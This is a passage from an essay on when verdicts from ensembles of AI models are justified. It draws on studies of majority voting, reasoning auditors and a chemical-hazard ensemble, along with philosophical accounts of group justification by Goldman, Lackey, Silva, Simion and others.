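Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested how much extra votes help when nothing checks the answers. They put yes-or-no questions to five open models from three families. The questions came from the very hard benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the factual question set BoolQ, the common-sense test Com2Sense, and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training. They drew 25 answers from each model to each question, so voting used 25 times as much computation as a single answer. The results for the two largest models are typical.

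| Questions | GPT-OSS-120B, average single answer | GPT-OSS-120B, majority of 25 | Qwen3-235B, average single answer | Qwen3-235B, majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (35) | 11.7% | 8.7% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| BoolQ (100) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Com2Sense (100) | 65.0% | 41.2% | 75.6% | 77.1% |
| Forecasts (100) | 49.3% | 45.4% | 51.8% | 52.1% |

Pooling all five models gave 125 votes per question, but none of the five methods of combining them, including weighting votes by confidence, was consistently better than a single answer. The question sets are small, so a real gain of a few points could have gone undetected. Humanity's Last Exam was also built from questions that leading models had got wrong, and Condorcet's theorem already predicts that voting lowers accuracy when voters are usually wrong.

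The fall from 65.0% to 41.2% is possible because correct answers have no effect on the result of a vote when they are in the minority. Suppose that all 25 answers are correct on 41% of the questions, and that exactly 10 of the 25 are correct on each of the others. About 65% of all the answers are then correct, but the majority is right on only 41% of the questions. Real answers would not split so evenly, so the example shows only that the two figures are compatible.

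Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models 10,000 strings of random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. No choice was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than they would by chance, with correlations of up to 0.35. So agreement between models can come from shared tendencies unrelated to the question.

For comparison, they drew 200 answers to each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark and did the same with problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The most frequent answer was wrong on 3.9% to 25.8% of the MATH problems, depending on the model, and on 3.9% to 75.8% of the AIME problems. In their view, extra samples help in mathematics because a checker can filter out the wrong answers, but extra samples only reinforce shared mistakes when there is no checker.

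This view is partly right, because a checker can find a correct answer that only one sample in 200 contains, which no vote could do. But self-consistency, which only counts answers, also works well in mathematics. On MATH, counting alone gave the right answer to at least 74% of the problems. A checker can't explain that result because none was used, so part of the difference between mathematics and forecasting must come from the members, which are more often right about mathematics than about the future.

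A final step that reads the members' reasoning can pick the correct answer even when only a minority of members gave it. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for groups of three small models. The system cuts each model's reasoning into short steps and merges matching steps into a tree that forks wherever the models diverge. At each fork another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better reasoning. The researchers trained the auditor on forks where one branch led to a correct answer and another to a wrong one, to keep it from simply following the more popular branch.

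The auditor was on average 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across four ways of organising the group and four benchmarks. A plain judge that compared the complete answers did about as well as the vote or slightly worse. The auditor's advantage was largest on school mathematics problems that the majority got wrong and a minority got right. The vote gets all of these wrong by definition, while the plain judge got 6.7% right and the auditor 65.4%. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time.

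The auditor's gains were similar on questions about facts. On MuSiQue, where each answer requires combining several facts, the vote was right 29.8% of the time and the trained auditor 34.2%. On TriviaQA's quiz questions, the figures were 59.9% and 63.4%. But in 83.1% of the vote's errors on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA, none of the three models had given the correct answer. The auditor could not correct these errors because it only chooses among existing answers.

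The published figures also imply that on MuSiQue the auditor corrected about 186 wrong verdicts and overturned about 80 correct ones. When the researchers shuffled the order of the branches, the auditor changed its decision on 11.9% of the questions tested, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. Its decisions evidently don't depend only on the quality of the reasoning.

Reading the reasoning exposes some errors better than others. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one model challenges another's answers, found that a questioner can spot a contradiction or an invalid step without knowing the subject. It has more trouble when the other model is confidently wrong about a fact, because there may be no bad step to find. Some questioners also raise objections but then accept any confident reply.

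If all three candidates are wrong, an auditor that has to choose one will give a false verdict, while a good checker can reject all three and leave the question open. But the checker can't supply the correct answer either. Even a perfect checker depends on the members, because there is no verdict to justify unless one of them is right.

### Groups that know what no member knows

Some philosophers similarly think that a group's justification can be independent of its members. In *Review of ‘The Epistemology of Groups’*, a discussion of Lackey's book, Simion (2022) defends Alexander Bird's version of this view. On Bird's account of "social knowing", a scientific community can know something that no individual scientist knows, as long as the information is accessible to its members and plays the right role in the community's work.

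Simion uses the example of a ship's crew described by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. As the ship approaches port, each crew member tracks a different landmark and records its position, and a system combines the records to work out where the ship is and how it is moving. The crew knows that the ship is travelling north at 12 miles per hour, although no single member does. Lackey objects that knowledge should be enough to act on, but groups act only through their members, who can't properly act on something they don't know. Simion replies that a group's action can be made up of many partial contributions, as when the crew brings the ship safely into port, which no sailor could do alone.

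The ship is a good counterexample to the idea that some member must already believe the verdict, but the members' reliability still matters. If a sailor takes careless readings, the calculated position will be wrong however well the system combines them. Like the employees with the password, each sailor contributes a piece of information that has to be right. With a proof checker, by contrast, a member's carelessness cannot make an accepted theorem false.

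In a more extreme example, the group reaches the opposite conclusion from its members. Every juror in a murder trial has heard a reliable report that someone saw the defendant running from the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has ruled the report inadmissible because it is hearsay. The jury considers only the admissible evidence and concludes that the defendant is innocent. No juror is justified in believing this, since each of them knows about the report, but many philosophers think that the jury as a group is justified.

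The joint acceptance account explains how this could be so. As Lackey describes it in an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, a group's reasons are those that its members jointly accept, or would accept, as the group's reasons. Members accept something in this sense when they commit to acting as if it were true, which they can do without believing it. The jurors accept only the admissible evidence, so the jury's justification depends only on that evidence. The equivalent in an ensemble is a final step that receives only what a filter lets through.

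Lackey's main objection is that a group could choose its reasons dishonestly. She imagines that everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows that smoking causes lung cancer, but for legal and financial reasons nobody will accept this on the company's behalf. If the company relies instead on a few small studies whose subjects all happened to stay healthy, the joint acceptance account implies that it justifiedly believes smoking to be safe, which Lackey calls absurd. The final-step view faces the same problem if it assesses only how the final step handles the answers that reach it. A hospital that wanted fewer fracture diagnoses could remove the model that reports the most fractures, and the view would still count the ensemble's verdict as justified as long as the remaining votes were counted correctly.

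She also denies that the jury is justified in the sense that matters. The law tells the jury to ignore the report, but the report is still good evidence that the defendant is guilty. The jury may be legally justified in its conclusion, but as far as the truth is concerned it is no better off than the jurors. (Lackey's own account ties a group's justification to its members' beliefs and evidence.)

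Simion replies that "the jury" and "the jurors" are different groups, even though they contain the same people. The jurors are just people who have heard a reliable report and have no good reason to ignore it. A jury exists only because certain rules make it one. Simion argues that since a jury's main task is to assess evidence, some of those rules, including the ban on hearsay, are about what to believe. So the jury is justified in believing that the defendant is innocent, even though the jurors are not.

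This can't be right for every rule that defines a group. A society might exist only on condition that its members ignore all photographs from space, but that would not justify it in believing that the Earth is flat. Simion can answer that the photograph rule has nothing to do with assessing evidence well, whereas the hearsay rule does. The obvious way to tell such rules apart is to check whether a group that follows the rule reaches more true verdicts over many cases. The hearsay rule might well pass. Lawyers cannot cross-examine an absent witness, and jurors may give second-hand reports too much weight, so excluding these reports could prevent more errors than it causes, even if it causes one in this trial. If that is why the jury is justified, its justification depends on how often trials with this rule reach the truth, which depends on the witnesses, the jurors and the vote together.

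## The view that only the reliability of the whole system counts

The hearsay rule is good for juries if trials that follow it reach more true verdicts. The whole-system view applies the same test to every group, so it holds that an AI ensemble's verdict is justified if and only if the ensemble as a whole is right often enough.

This view easily explains the cases that were difficult to explain on the member view. Three independent models that are each 70% reliable can produce a justified verdict even if the threshold for justification is 75%, because only their combined reliability of 78.4% counts.

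It also rejects some bad ensembles that the member view accepts. Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time, but their mistakes always come in pairs. The first and second are both wrong on 15% of questions, the first and third on another 15%, and the second and third on another 15%. The majority is then wrong on 45% of questions, and every split verdict is false. Yet with a threshold of 65%, every member is justified, at least two members support every verdict, and the vote never turns three true answers into a false verdict. If the models were just as reliable individually but no two were ever wrong on the same question, the majority would always be right. The two cases differ only in how the members' errors overlap, which is a fact about the three models together.

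According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer Lackey and Jeffrey Dunn have criticized Goldman's account of groups and proposed alternatives. Dunn modifies the account but still bases justification on reliability. The idea of assessing whole systems is older, and Goldman once held a version of it for individuals. *Reliabilism: Holistic or simple?* (2012) explains that in *Epistemology and Cognition* he assessed the reliability of a person's total system of belief-forming processes, and that one apparent reason to do so is that the processes interact.

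Lackey's objections to Goldman also threaten other accounts based on reliability. Silva (2017), in *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible Group Belief*, summarises her demand that an account of group justification be sensitive both to the evidence that enough of the group's operative members have and to the evidence they should have had. The whole-system view can meet part of this demand. A tobacco company that accepts only convenient evidence will form many false beliefs, so its process is unreliable however carefully it reasons from the studies it keeps. Likewise, a hospital that removes the model reporting the most fractures has changed its ensemble, and if the new ensemble misses too many fractures, its verdicts are no longer justified.

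A harder case for the view is an ensemble that is reliable but discards relevant information from one of its members. Suppose one model's output includes a note that the X-ray carries another patient's name, but the script that counts the votes discards everything except "yes" and "no". Such mix-ups are rare, so the ensemble may still be right 95% of the time, but it seems wrong to call this verdict justified. Goldman's 1979 paper suggests a reply. A belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. Here, a script that read the notes would have withheld the verdict. But developers can always add one more check, so someone has to decide which checks count as available. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that justification depends on more than the reliability of the process the ensemble actually used.

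### Why a voting rule has no reliability of its own

The final-step view holds only if final steps are good or bad in themselves. This is true of a sound proof checker but not of a vote. Bradley and Thompson (2011), in *A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule*, define the reliability of a voting rule as a function that takes the members' reliabilities and gives the group's reliability. If independent voters each accept a true claim 51% of the time, a majority of 1,005 voters accepts it 74% of the time and a majority of 10,005 accepts it 98% of the time. Under the same rule, if each voter accepts it only 49% of the time, the figures are 26% and 2%.

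Even the members' average reliability doesn't determine how reliable the majority is. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 64.8% of the time. If their reliabilities are instead 30%, 60% and 90%, the average is still 60%, but the majority is right 66.6% of the time.

The way a group divides up its question can change its verdict. Suppose five claims are all true, and each of 10,005 voters has a 51% chance of accepting each claim. If they vote on the claims one at a time, the group has an 89% chance of accepting all five. If they vote once on whether all five are true, the group is almost certain to answer no, because each voter has a 3.45% chance of accepting all five.

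One could still give majority voting its own score by averaging over the groups that might use it, which is how Bradley and Thompson define a rule's tendency to produce correct outcomes. But this score depends on how probable each kind of group is, so it describes the rule together with the groups likely to use it.

### How a better member can make a worse group

Making a member more reliable does not always help the group. Daoust (2022) gives a counterexample, the Puzzle of the Erratic Juror, in *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability*. One might infer that it always helps from Goldman's proportion principle, which favours groups with more justified members, other things being equal.

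A jury of five faces a mix of problems, 65% ordinary and 35% specialty. Regular jurors are right on 99% of the ordinary problems but only 50% of the specialty ones. Erratic jurors use odd methods that succeed on 10% of the ordinary problems and 90% of the specialty ones. For a given kind of problem, the jurors err independently.

| Juror or jury | Right on ordinary problems | Right on specialty problems | Right overall |
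|---|---|---|---|
| One regular juror | 99% | 50% | 81.9% |
| One erratic juror | 10% | 90% | 38.0% |
| Five regular jurors | over 99.9% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Three regular and two erratic jurors | 97.6% | 80% | 91.4% |

A jury of five regular jurors is right about 82.5% of the time, and replacing two of them with erratic jurors raises this to about 91%. On ordinary problems, the three regular jurors are nearly always right and form a majority, so the erratic jurors do little damage. On specialty problems, the regular jurors vote randomly, so the erratic jurors' two votes, which are usually right, have a large effect. Teaching the erratic jurors the regular methods would more than double their individual reliability but make the jury about 9 percentage points less reliable.

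With a third erratic juror, the two remaining regular jurors could no longer win a vote alone, and the jury would be right only about 49% of the time. Whether erratic jurors help or harm a jury therefore depends on how many of them there are and who else is voting.

The jurors would do best if each used the regular methods on ordinary problems and the erratic methods on specialty problems. Five jurors who did this would be right on 99.7% of all problems. But Daoust points out that they would have to know which kind of problem they faced, and often they won't. He suggests that the puzzle could arise when experts screen research proposals by voting separately. A programme officer who dismissed the screener with the worst record might lose the only one who can recognise a certain kind of promising proposal.

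Daoust offers Goldman two ways to keep his principle. The first is to read "other things being equal" so strictly that it rules out any change in a juror's methods, but the principle then could not help a developer decide whether to replace a model. The second is to assess jurors separately for each kind of problem. Erratic jurors are reliable on specialty problems, which explains why they help there. This second way is better, and it can be made exact. If members err independently within each kind of problem, making one of them more accurate on every kind can never make a majority vote less accurate. The principle can fail for overall scores, because a member's score can rise while the member gets worse at the questions on which the group needs help.

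The puzzle belongs to a wider debate about the independence of individual and group rationality, which Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks discuss in *The Independence Thesis*. According to this thesis, rational individuals can form an irrational group, and vice versa. For example, a scientist who clings to a favourite theory against strong evidence may reason poorly, but she can keep her field from abandoning a good theory too early.

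Mayo-Wilson and colleagues examine the independence thesis with a model in which scientists repeatedly choose among several lines of research, each with an unknown average payoff. Each scientist sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network. Two of the theorems suggest that a good rule for a scientific community may permit, or even require, every member to use a method that would be irrational for a scientist working alone. But Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also stress that the thesis covers many different claims, some true and some false, depending on the standards used to judge the individuals and the group.

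This caution applies to Daoust's result, which concerns reliability rather than rationality. An erratic juror who has no way of knowing her record might be perfectly rational. The result also doesn't show that member reliability and group reliability are unrelated, nor does Daoust claim that it does. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about supposed real-world cases of rational groups with irrational members. Their main example is information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices, and they argue that these can be redescribed as a form of cooperation.

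A member's overall reliability does not determine whether adding that member will make a verdict more reliable. The arithmetic establishes this, and it is the only claim from this debate that the whole-system view depends on.

### What each part contributes to an average

For ensembles that average numbers, an exact formula gives how much the members' accuracy and their differences each affect the ensemble's error. Suppose three models estimate a quantity as 8, 12 and 13, and its true value is 10. The average is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1.

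The models' own squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, with a mean of 5.67. Their squared distances from the ensemble's average of 11 are 9, 1 and 4, with a mean of 4.67. This second figure measures how spread out the estimates are, and 5.67 − 4.67 = 1. The same relation always holds:

ensemble's squared error = mean squared error of members − mean squared spread.

Each member's error is the sum of two parts, the difference between its answer and the average answer and the difference between the average answer and the truth. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products cancel when we add up the members, because the members' differences from the average sum to zero. The members' mean squared error therefore equals their mean squared difference from the average plus the ensemble's squared error.

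Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never greater than the members' mean squared error, but it may well be greater than the best member's. Disagreement isn't useful in itself, because adding random noise to the estimates typically increases the members' errors at least as much as it increases the spread.

The formula shows another way that improving one member can make the group less accurate. Daoust imagines three people guessing the weight of an ox. Anna guesses 120 pounds too high, Bob 60 pounds too low and Carol 30 pounds too low, so their average is only 10 pounds too high. If Anna's guess were exactly right, the average would be 30 pounds too low. Anna is the worst guesser of the three, but the group needs her error to offset Bob's and Carol's.

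Errors in votes between distinct options don't cancel in this way. In another of Daoust's examples, Bob is guilty of murder, but seven jurors vote for Anna and six for Carl. The jurors make different mistakes, and the jury still convicts the wrong person. A formula for votes has to include how often too many members are wrong at the same time.

### What happens when the vote itself can fail

The software that counts votes can also go wrong, for instance by misreading an answer or losing one. Let v be the probability that it does, and let F be the probability that so many members are wrong that a correct count gives a false verdict. The ensemble fails if the count fails, or if the count works and too many members are wrong. Its probability of failure is therefore

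v + (1 − v)F.

For three independent models that each fail 30% of the time, the probability F that the majority is wrong is 0.216. If the probability v of a faulty count is 0.05, the ensemble fails with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.216 = 0.255. Voting is still better than using a single model, but faulty counting removes nearly half of the improvement. If v rose above about 0.107, a single model would be better. Extra members can reduce F, but they can't bring the failure rate below v.

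*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to assess an ensemble that reads chemical safety records. Three models read saved web pages of the European Chemicals Agency and listed the official hazard codes for each substance. A vote kept each code that most models reported, and an answer counted as correct only if the whole set of codes matched the agency's record. Each model read the pages for nine substances ten times, which made 270 calls. The researchers excluded three calls because of server errors.

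They then estimated failure rates for a workload in which 20% of substances have one hazard code and 80% have several. The ranges below show how much the estimates change under different starting assumptions. The last column counts each substance as one test, which a model fails if it gets most of its ten readings wrong.

| System | Failures | Estimated failure rate, by call | Estimated failure rate, by substance |
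|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (best) | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash (middle) | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B (worst) | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Ensemble, calculated from its members | – | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |
| Ensemble, from its own verdicts | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% |

Measured by call, the ensemble is clearly better than the middle and worst models but not clearly better than the best. The calculated figures assume that the count fails once in a thousand times. If it failed on 5% of questions, the ensemble's range would be 8.3–10.8%, and it would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that developers should compare an ensemble with its best member, since they could use that member alone.

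The ranges by substance are much wider, and they overlap too much to show whether the ensemble or the best model is more reliable. They are also fairer, because ten readings of the same page are not independent tests. All seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. The nine substances were a convenience sample, and the models may have reproduced some of the codes from their training data instead of reading them.

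The ensemble failed only once, when a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree on each code, and one of them left out a code for acetone. The formula did not include this fallback rule. Whenever all three models voted, the ensemble returned the right codes, even when one model was wrong. A description of the system that covers only the three models and a majority vote would therefore not account for the failure.

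### Which questions the reliability is measured on

An ensemble's accuracy of 78.4% applies only to some range of questions, and defenders of the whole-system view have to specify which range counts. This is a version of the generality problem in philosophy. In a standard example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree near his house. The process that led to his belief was an instance of perception, of vision, and of seeing a maple tree in good light. Each of these types of process has its own reliability, and it isn't obvious which one determines whether his belief is justified.

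The problem is serious for the three-model ensemble, which split two to one on today's X-ray. Suppose the models are independent and each is right 70% of the time. We can describe the process behind the verdict in at least three ways.

| Description of the process | Share of verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| A majority vote of these three models | 78.4% |
| A two-to-one vote of these three models | 70% |
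| A vote of these three models on this X-ray, if each always gives the same answer to the same image | 100% or 0% |

The overall figure of 78.4% combines unanimous verdicts, which are right 92.7% of the time, with split verdicts, which are right 70% of the time. If the threshold for justification is 75%, today's verdict is justified on the first description, which covers all verdicts, and unjustified on the second, which covers only split ones. On the third, it is justified exactly when it is true, so there is no difference between a justified verdict and a correct one. For split votes, the whole-system view can explain how three unjustified answers produce a justified verdict only if we ignore the split.

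The mix of questions can matter just as much. Suppose an ensemble of the same three models reports a fracture only when all three do. It will detect 34.3% of fractures and correctly clear 97.3% of healthy bones. In a clinic where 10% of X-rays show fractures, it is right 91% of the time. Where 90% do, the same ensemble is right 41% of the time.

Time causes a similar difficulty, which the philosopher Matthew Frise calls the temporality problem. Weather forecasts are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago, so anyone assessing a belief based on a forecast has to decide which years to count. For an ensemble, an update to just one model may make last month's record irrelevant.

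Reliabilists have proposed several solutions. James Beebe starts with the procedure that processed the information and narrows the class of cases until dividing it further would make no statistical difference to reliability. This rule would separate split votes from unanimous ones, as it should. But Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that it either fails to pick out a single class or makes reliability the same as truth. Ensembles whose members always give the same answer to the same image illustrate the second problem, because dividing the cases by image keeps making a difference until only one image is left.

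Jack Lyons proposes a similar rule, which describes a process by its complete algorithm and by conditions, such as lighting, that affect it in regular ways. For an ensemble, the description would include the model versions, the instructions to each model and the image quality. The resulting classes would be narrow, but each would cover more than a single X-ray.

Olsson instead relies on how ordinary people classify things. When Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to name objects, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-sized category, such as "dog" instead of "animal" or "labrador". In a later study by Martin Jönsson, people who watched film clips also tended to agree on how the characters reached their conclusions. Perhaps most people would describe what the ensemble did as "the models took a vote", which would support the figure of 78.4%. But a radiologist who knows that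 split votes are less reliable has a good reason to reject that description, no matter how many people prefer it.

Juan Comesaña argues in reply that every theory of justified belief has this problem, because any such theory must say what a belief is based on. Goldman points out that the problem also arises outside philosophy. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80% of her basketball shots can conclude that her method is reliable without being able to describe it in detail. That seems right as long as her success rate is high under every reasonable description of her method. But if she makes nearly all her shots from the centre and few from the corner, her overall record is a poor guide to her next shot from the corner.

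One condition for a principled choice is that the class should depend on features we can identify without already knowing the right answer. Tunctürk and colleagues sorted substances by the number of hazard codes in the official record, which worked for analysing their test. But nobody could sort a new substance this way without first looking up the answer the ensemble is supposed to find. They suggest that a developer would need a substitute, such as the size of the molecule.

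The class should take account of the features that pass this test and affect how often the ensemble is right, including the split in the vote. It must not be so narrow that it contains only one question. If it still contains different kinds of question, their proportions should match the ensemble's actual use. Engineers call these proportions an operational profile. In the chemical study, the researchers assumed one. When they let the share of substances with a single code vary between 5% and 35%, instead of fixing it at 20%, the ensemble's estimated range widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.

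Narrow classes are hard to test because each contains few past cases. That limits what a user can learn from an ensemble's record, but it doesn't make a broad class the right one. An ensemble may be unreliable on X-rays of children even if the hospital has tested it on only three such X-rays.

Comesaña has suggested a way to choose the class that draws on the opposing tradition in epistemology. He proposes that the relevant process is always forming a certain belief on the basis of certain evidence. If a script sees only two votes for yes and one for no, its evidence is that split, and the relevant figure is 70%. If a judge also examines the X-ray, its evidence includes the dark line on the bone, and the relevant figure is how often there is a fracture when such a line appears with such a vote. This is less arbitrary than choosing a class by hand, but it gives up the idea that only reliability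 counts, because we have to know what the evidence is before we can tell which reliability matters.

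## The view that justification depends on evidence and reasons

An ensemble that reads X-rays and is right 95% of the time may report one fracture because of a clear break in the bone and another because of a smudge on the film. Both verdicts have the same reliability figure. On the evidence view, the first is justified and the second isn't, even if both are true, because only the first is based on good evidence.

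On this view, a single person's belief is justified if it fits all the evidence that person has. In Silva's example, knowing that Tweety is a bird is a good reason to think that she can fly, but not for someone who also knows that her wings have been cut. In a group, however, the evidence is spread among the members, and perhaps nobody has all of it. Philosophers who apply the view to groups therefore disagree about whose evidence counts and what the members must do with it.

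### Lackey's museum guards

Goldman counted his museum guards as justified because each of the sixty who expected a theft had good grounds. Lackey changes the example so that the grounds conflict. Twenty guards have good evidence that Albert, and only Albert, is planning to steal a famous painting. Another twenty have good evidence that only Bernard is, and the rest suspect other colleagues in the same way. All 100 are justified in believing that some guard is planning a theft. But if the guards who suspect Albert are right, those who suspect Bernard are wrong, so nobody could accept all these grounds at once. Lackey concludes that the group's belief is unjustified.

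In her second example, the grounds fit together, and all 100 guards justifiedly believe that a man stole a painting. But for each reason they have, some guard knows something that defeats it. For instance, one guard might have seen a man carry out a large parcel, while another knows that the parcel contained a lamp. Under Goldman's proportion principle, both groups are justified to the highest degree, since every member is justified.

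Lackey's own account rules out both. It concerns a group's operative members, who are the ones with a role in settling what the group believes. A group justifiedly believes a claim if and only if two conditions hold:

1. A significant percentage of the operative members justifiedly believe the claim, and the grounds of their beliefs are coherent when added together.
2. If the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, as their duties as individuals and as members require, no further evidence would come up that, added to those grounds, leaves the claim insufficiently probable.

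The guards who suspect different colleagues fail the first condition. The guards who believe the thief was a man fail the second, because the lamp would come up in a full discussion.

The second condition explains what was wrong with the ensemble that discarded a model's note about another patient's name. If the models had shared their evidence, the note would have undermined the verdict. The discussion doesn't have to take place, so a bare vote can satisfy the condition if the members have nothing damaging to disclose. A final step that compares the members' reasoning where it diverges, as Yang and colleagues' auditor does, carries out part of the discussion that Lackey treats as hypothetical.

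### Silva's alternative

Silva agrees that a group must take its members' evidence into account, but he thinks Lackey is wrong to require that the members themselves be justified. He imagines a jury that knows that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that several eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints cover the weapon. Each juror privately concludes that the defendant is guilty after reading in tea leaves that this evidence makes guilt overwhelmingly likely. This is a terrible way to reason from good evidence, so no juror's belief is justified. In the jury room, the jurors reason properly from the evidence alone to a guilty verdict. Silva thinks that the jury is then justified, even though none of the jurors is.

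Silva argues that people can recognise an argument as good and still hold their belief for the old reason, so the jurors may not adopt the good argument even after hearing it. If he is right, a group's reasoning can differ in quality from each member's, even when they all have the same evidence and reach the same answer.

He also objects that Lackey doesn't specify how long the imagined discussion lasts, and some evidence might come up only after months or years. Worse, her condition says that damaging evidence *would not* come up. On the standard reading of "would not", this is false if the evidence comes up in even a few of the possible discussions most like what would actually happen. So a group could lose its justification because its members might, with great luck, have thought of a sophisticated counterargument. This is a real difficulty with language models, since a developer can nearly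 always let them argue for longer.

Silva's account drops the imagined discussion. A group justifiedly believes a claim on the basis of some evidence if and only if

1. the evidence is a sufficient reason to believe the claim, and the total evidence of enough operative members contains nothing that would make it insufficient; and
2. the group is responsible in believing the claim on that basis.

Silva holds that a group is responsible when enough operative members have done what their role requires and the group properly bases its belief on the evidence. He leaves open exactly what "properly" means.

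Silva tests the account on three detectives who have to find out whether someone stole a painting. The only possible thieves are three men called Hank. In the first version, each detective has different evidence against the same Hank, and they tell one another only that their evidence points to a theft. Silva counts the team as justified. In the second version, each detective has strong evidence that a different Hank stole the painting alone, and Silva counts the team as unjustified. In the third, all the evidence points to a theft, but the detectives stopped looking after ten minutes. Five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. Silva again counts the team as unjustified, because detectives ought to look for longer than that.

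The first and third verdicts are convincing, but the second is doubtful. Silva argues that the detectives' combined evidence supports none of the three accusations and so doesn't support the claim that there was a theft. That doesn't follow. Before a fair lottery, we have excellent evidence that one of the tickets will win, but no good evidence that any particular ticket will.

Suppose there was initially a 50% chance that the painting had been stolen, and the three Hanks were equally likely to be the thief. Suppose also that each detective's evidence is 100 times as likely if his own suspect did it as if another Hank or nobody did, and that the three bodies of evidence are otherwise independent. A detective with only his own evidence should be 95% sure of his suspect and 97% sure of a theft. When the three combine their evidence, the probability that any particular Hank did it drops to 33%,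 but the probability of a theft rises to 99%.

Conflict weakens justification more when it casts doubt on the evidence itself. If three witnesses each swear that they watched a different man take the painting alone, at least two are wrong about what they saw, and perhaps none of them saw the theft. Lackey's guards could be in either situation, depending on their evidence.

### Objections to Lackey's account

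It isn't obvious why the combined evidence of the members should limit what a group may believe. Not everything a member knows can belong to the group's evidence. A nurse knows her bank balance, but the hospital doesn't. And if everything members knew counted, the group would have contradictory evidence whenever two members disagreed about a fact.

Lackey's own work on testimony rules out another reply she might give, that a group learns from its members as a hearer learns from a speaker and so can be no better placed than they are. In one of her best-known examples, a creationist teaches evolution accurately, and the pupils come to know things that their teacher doesn't believe. If a hearer can be better placed than the speaker, a group could be better placed than its members. It would need members who report reliably, a reliable way of taking in their reports, and no sign that something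 is wrong. A museum that heard only "yes" from 100 careful guards might then be justified in expecting a theft.

Koscholke uses the example of the lemonade company against Lackey's first condition. No employee has an answer, so there are no justified beliefs to count and no grounds to combine. Yet the second condition is fully met, because the employees' statements together entail the last character of the password. To argue that the group already knows the password, Koscholke imagines people passing written requests for it into a room. The same answer would come out whether the room contained one person who knows the password or the whole group of employees. But the employees can answer only after combining their statements, so the answer shows what they know by then, not what they knew before the request.

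Lackey can accept the result once a judge has put the statements together, because she allows the "significant percentage" to be as small as one member with dictatorial power. If the judge counts as an operative member, it fits this description, since its answer is justified and settles the verdict.

Simion argues that Lackey gives too much importance to operative members. In the imaginary country of Darmania, almost everyone believes in witches without any evidence. Only the king and his three-member government know that witches don't exist. Since they are the operative members, Lackey's account implies that Darmanians justifiedly believe that there are no witches, though it seems right to say that Darmanians believe in them. In a reversed case, the people know that there are no witches, and only the king and government believe in them, for no good reason. It now seems right to say that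 Darmanians know there are no witches, but Lackey's account implies that they don't.

A defender could answer that "Darmanians" refers to the population, whereas the king and government are operative members only of the state. Simion draws a similar distinction between the jury and the jurors in the hearsay case. But she adds that one can build similar cases for organised groups such as a philosophy department, where it is harder to distinguish two groups with the same name.

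Ensembles usually avoid this problem because the final step determines which members affect the verdict. Under the best weighted vote, two models that are 70% reliable have no influence on any verdict if the third is 90% reliable. It would be odd to call a verdict unjustified because those two had reached the same answer for poor reasons. But if one of them flags a wrong patient name, that evidence is a reason to withhold the verdict, whether or not the model's vote can affect it.

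### Whether software can be an operative member

Lackey's examples, which are juries, departments, guards and a tobacco company, are all made up of people. Nagel (2023), in *New Frontiers in Epistemic Evaluation*, asks how the account would handle Google. While at a conference, Nagel found a restaurant using Google's browser, followed Google's map there, stayed about 90 minutes and followed the map back to her hotel. She thinks that Google knows where she had dinner, although probably no employee has any belief about it, and she expects that looking would break the company's privacy rules. In contrast, a Starbucks barista who sold her a coffee for cash saw her, but Starbucks doesn't know that she was there.

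Nagel suggests that systems such as Google Maps might count as operative members, or that Google may be a new kind of agent. If it is, our habits of judging what others believe, which evolved for dealing with other humans, may not suit it. She says she is unsure. *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* offers a third possibility, that a group knows something if its structure for handling information works properly for the group's purposes. That structure may include devices that store or process information, so the devices don't need to be members.

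Lackey's requirement that members justifiedly believe the verdict is hard to apply to an ensemble, because all of its members are models, which may not believe anything. The rest of the account is easier to apply. Anyone can check whether the models' written explanations fit together, or whether one of them contains information that undermines the verdict, without first deciding what the models believe.

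Nagel also doubts that Lackey's account prevents a group from choosing its evidence dishonestly. Lackey hoped to prevent this by tying a group's justification to its individual members, who can't decide what evidence they have. But a tobacco company could fill its board with people who have never heard that smoking is harmful, and show them only reassuring studies. The new members would answer sensibly from the evidence they had, and might reveal nothing damaging even if they told each other everything they knew. A developer could do the same to an ensemble by training every member on carefully selected data. Silva's account handles this better if a board member's duties include asking where the studies came from. It is less clear who has that duty in an ensemble, unless the developer does.

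### Voting on reasons and voting on conclusions

Suppose an ensemble has to give reasons for its verdict on whether a bone is fractured. It must decide whether a dark line crosses the bone (P) and whether the bone has finished growing (Q), since a growing bone has a natural gap that can look like a break. For simplicity, assume the bone is fractured exactly when P and Q are both true.

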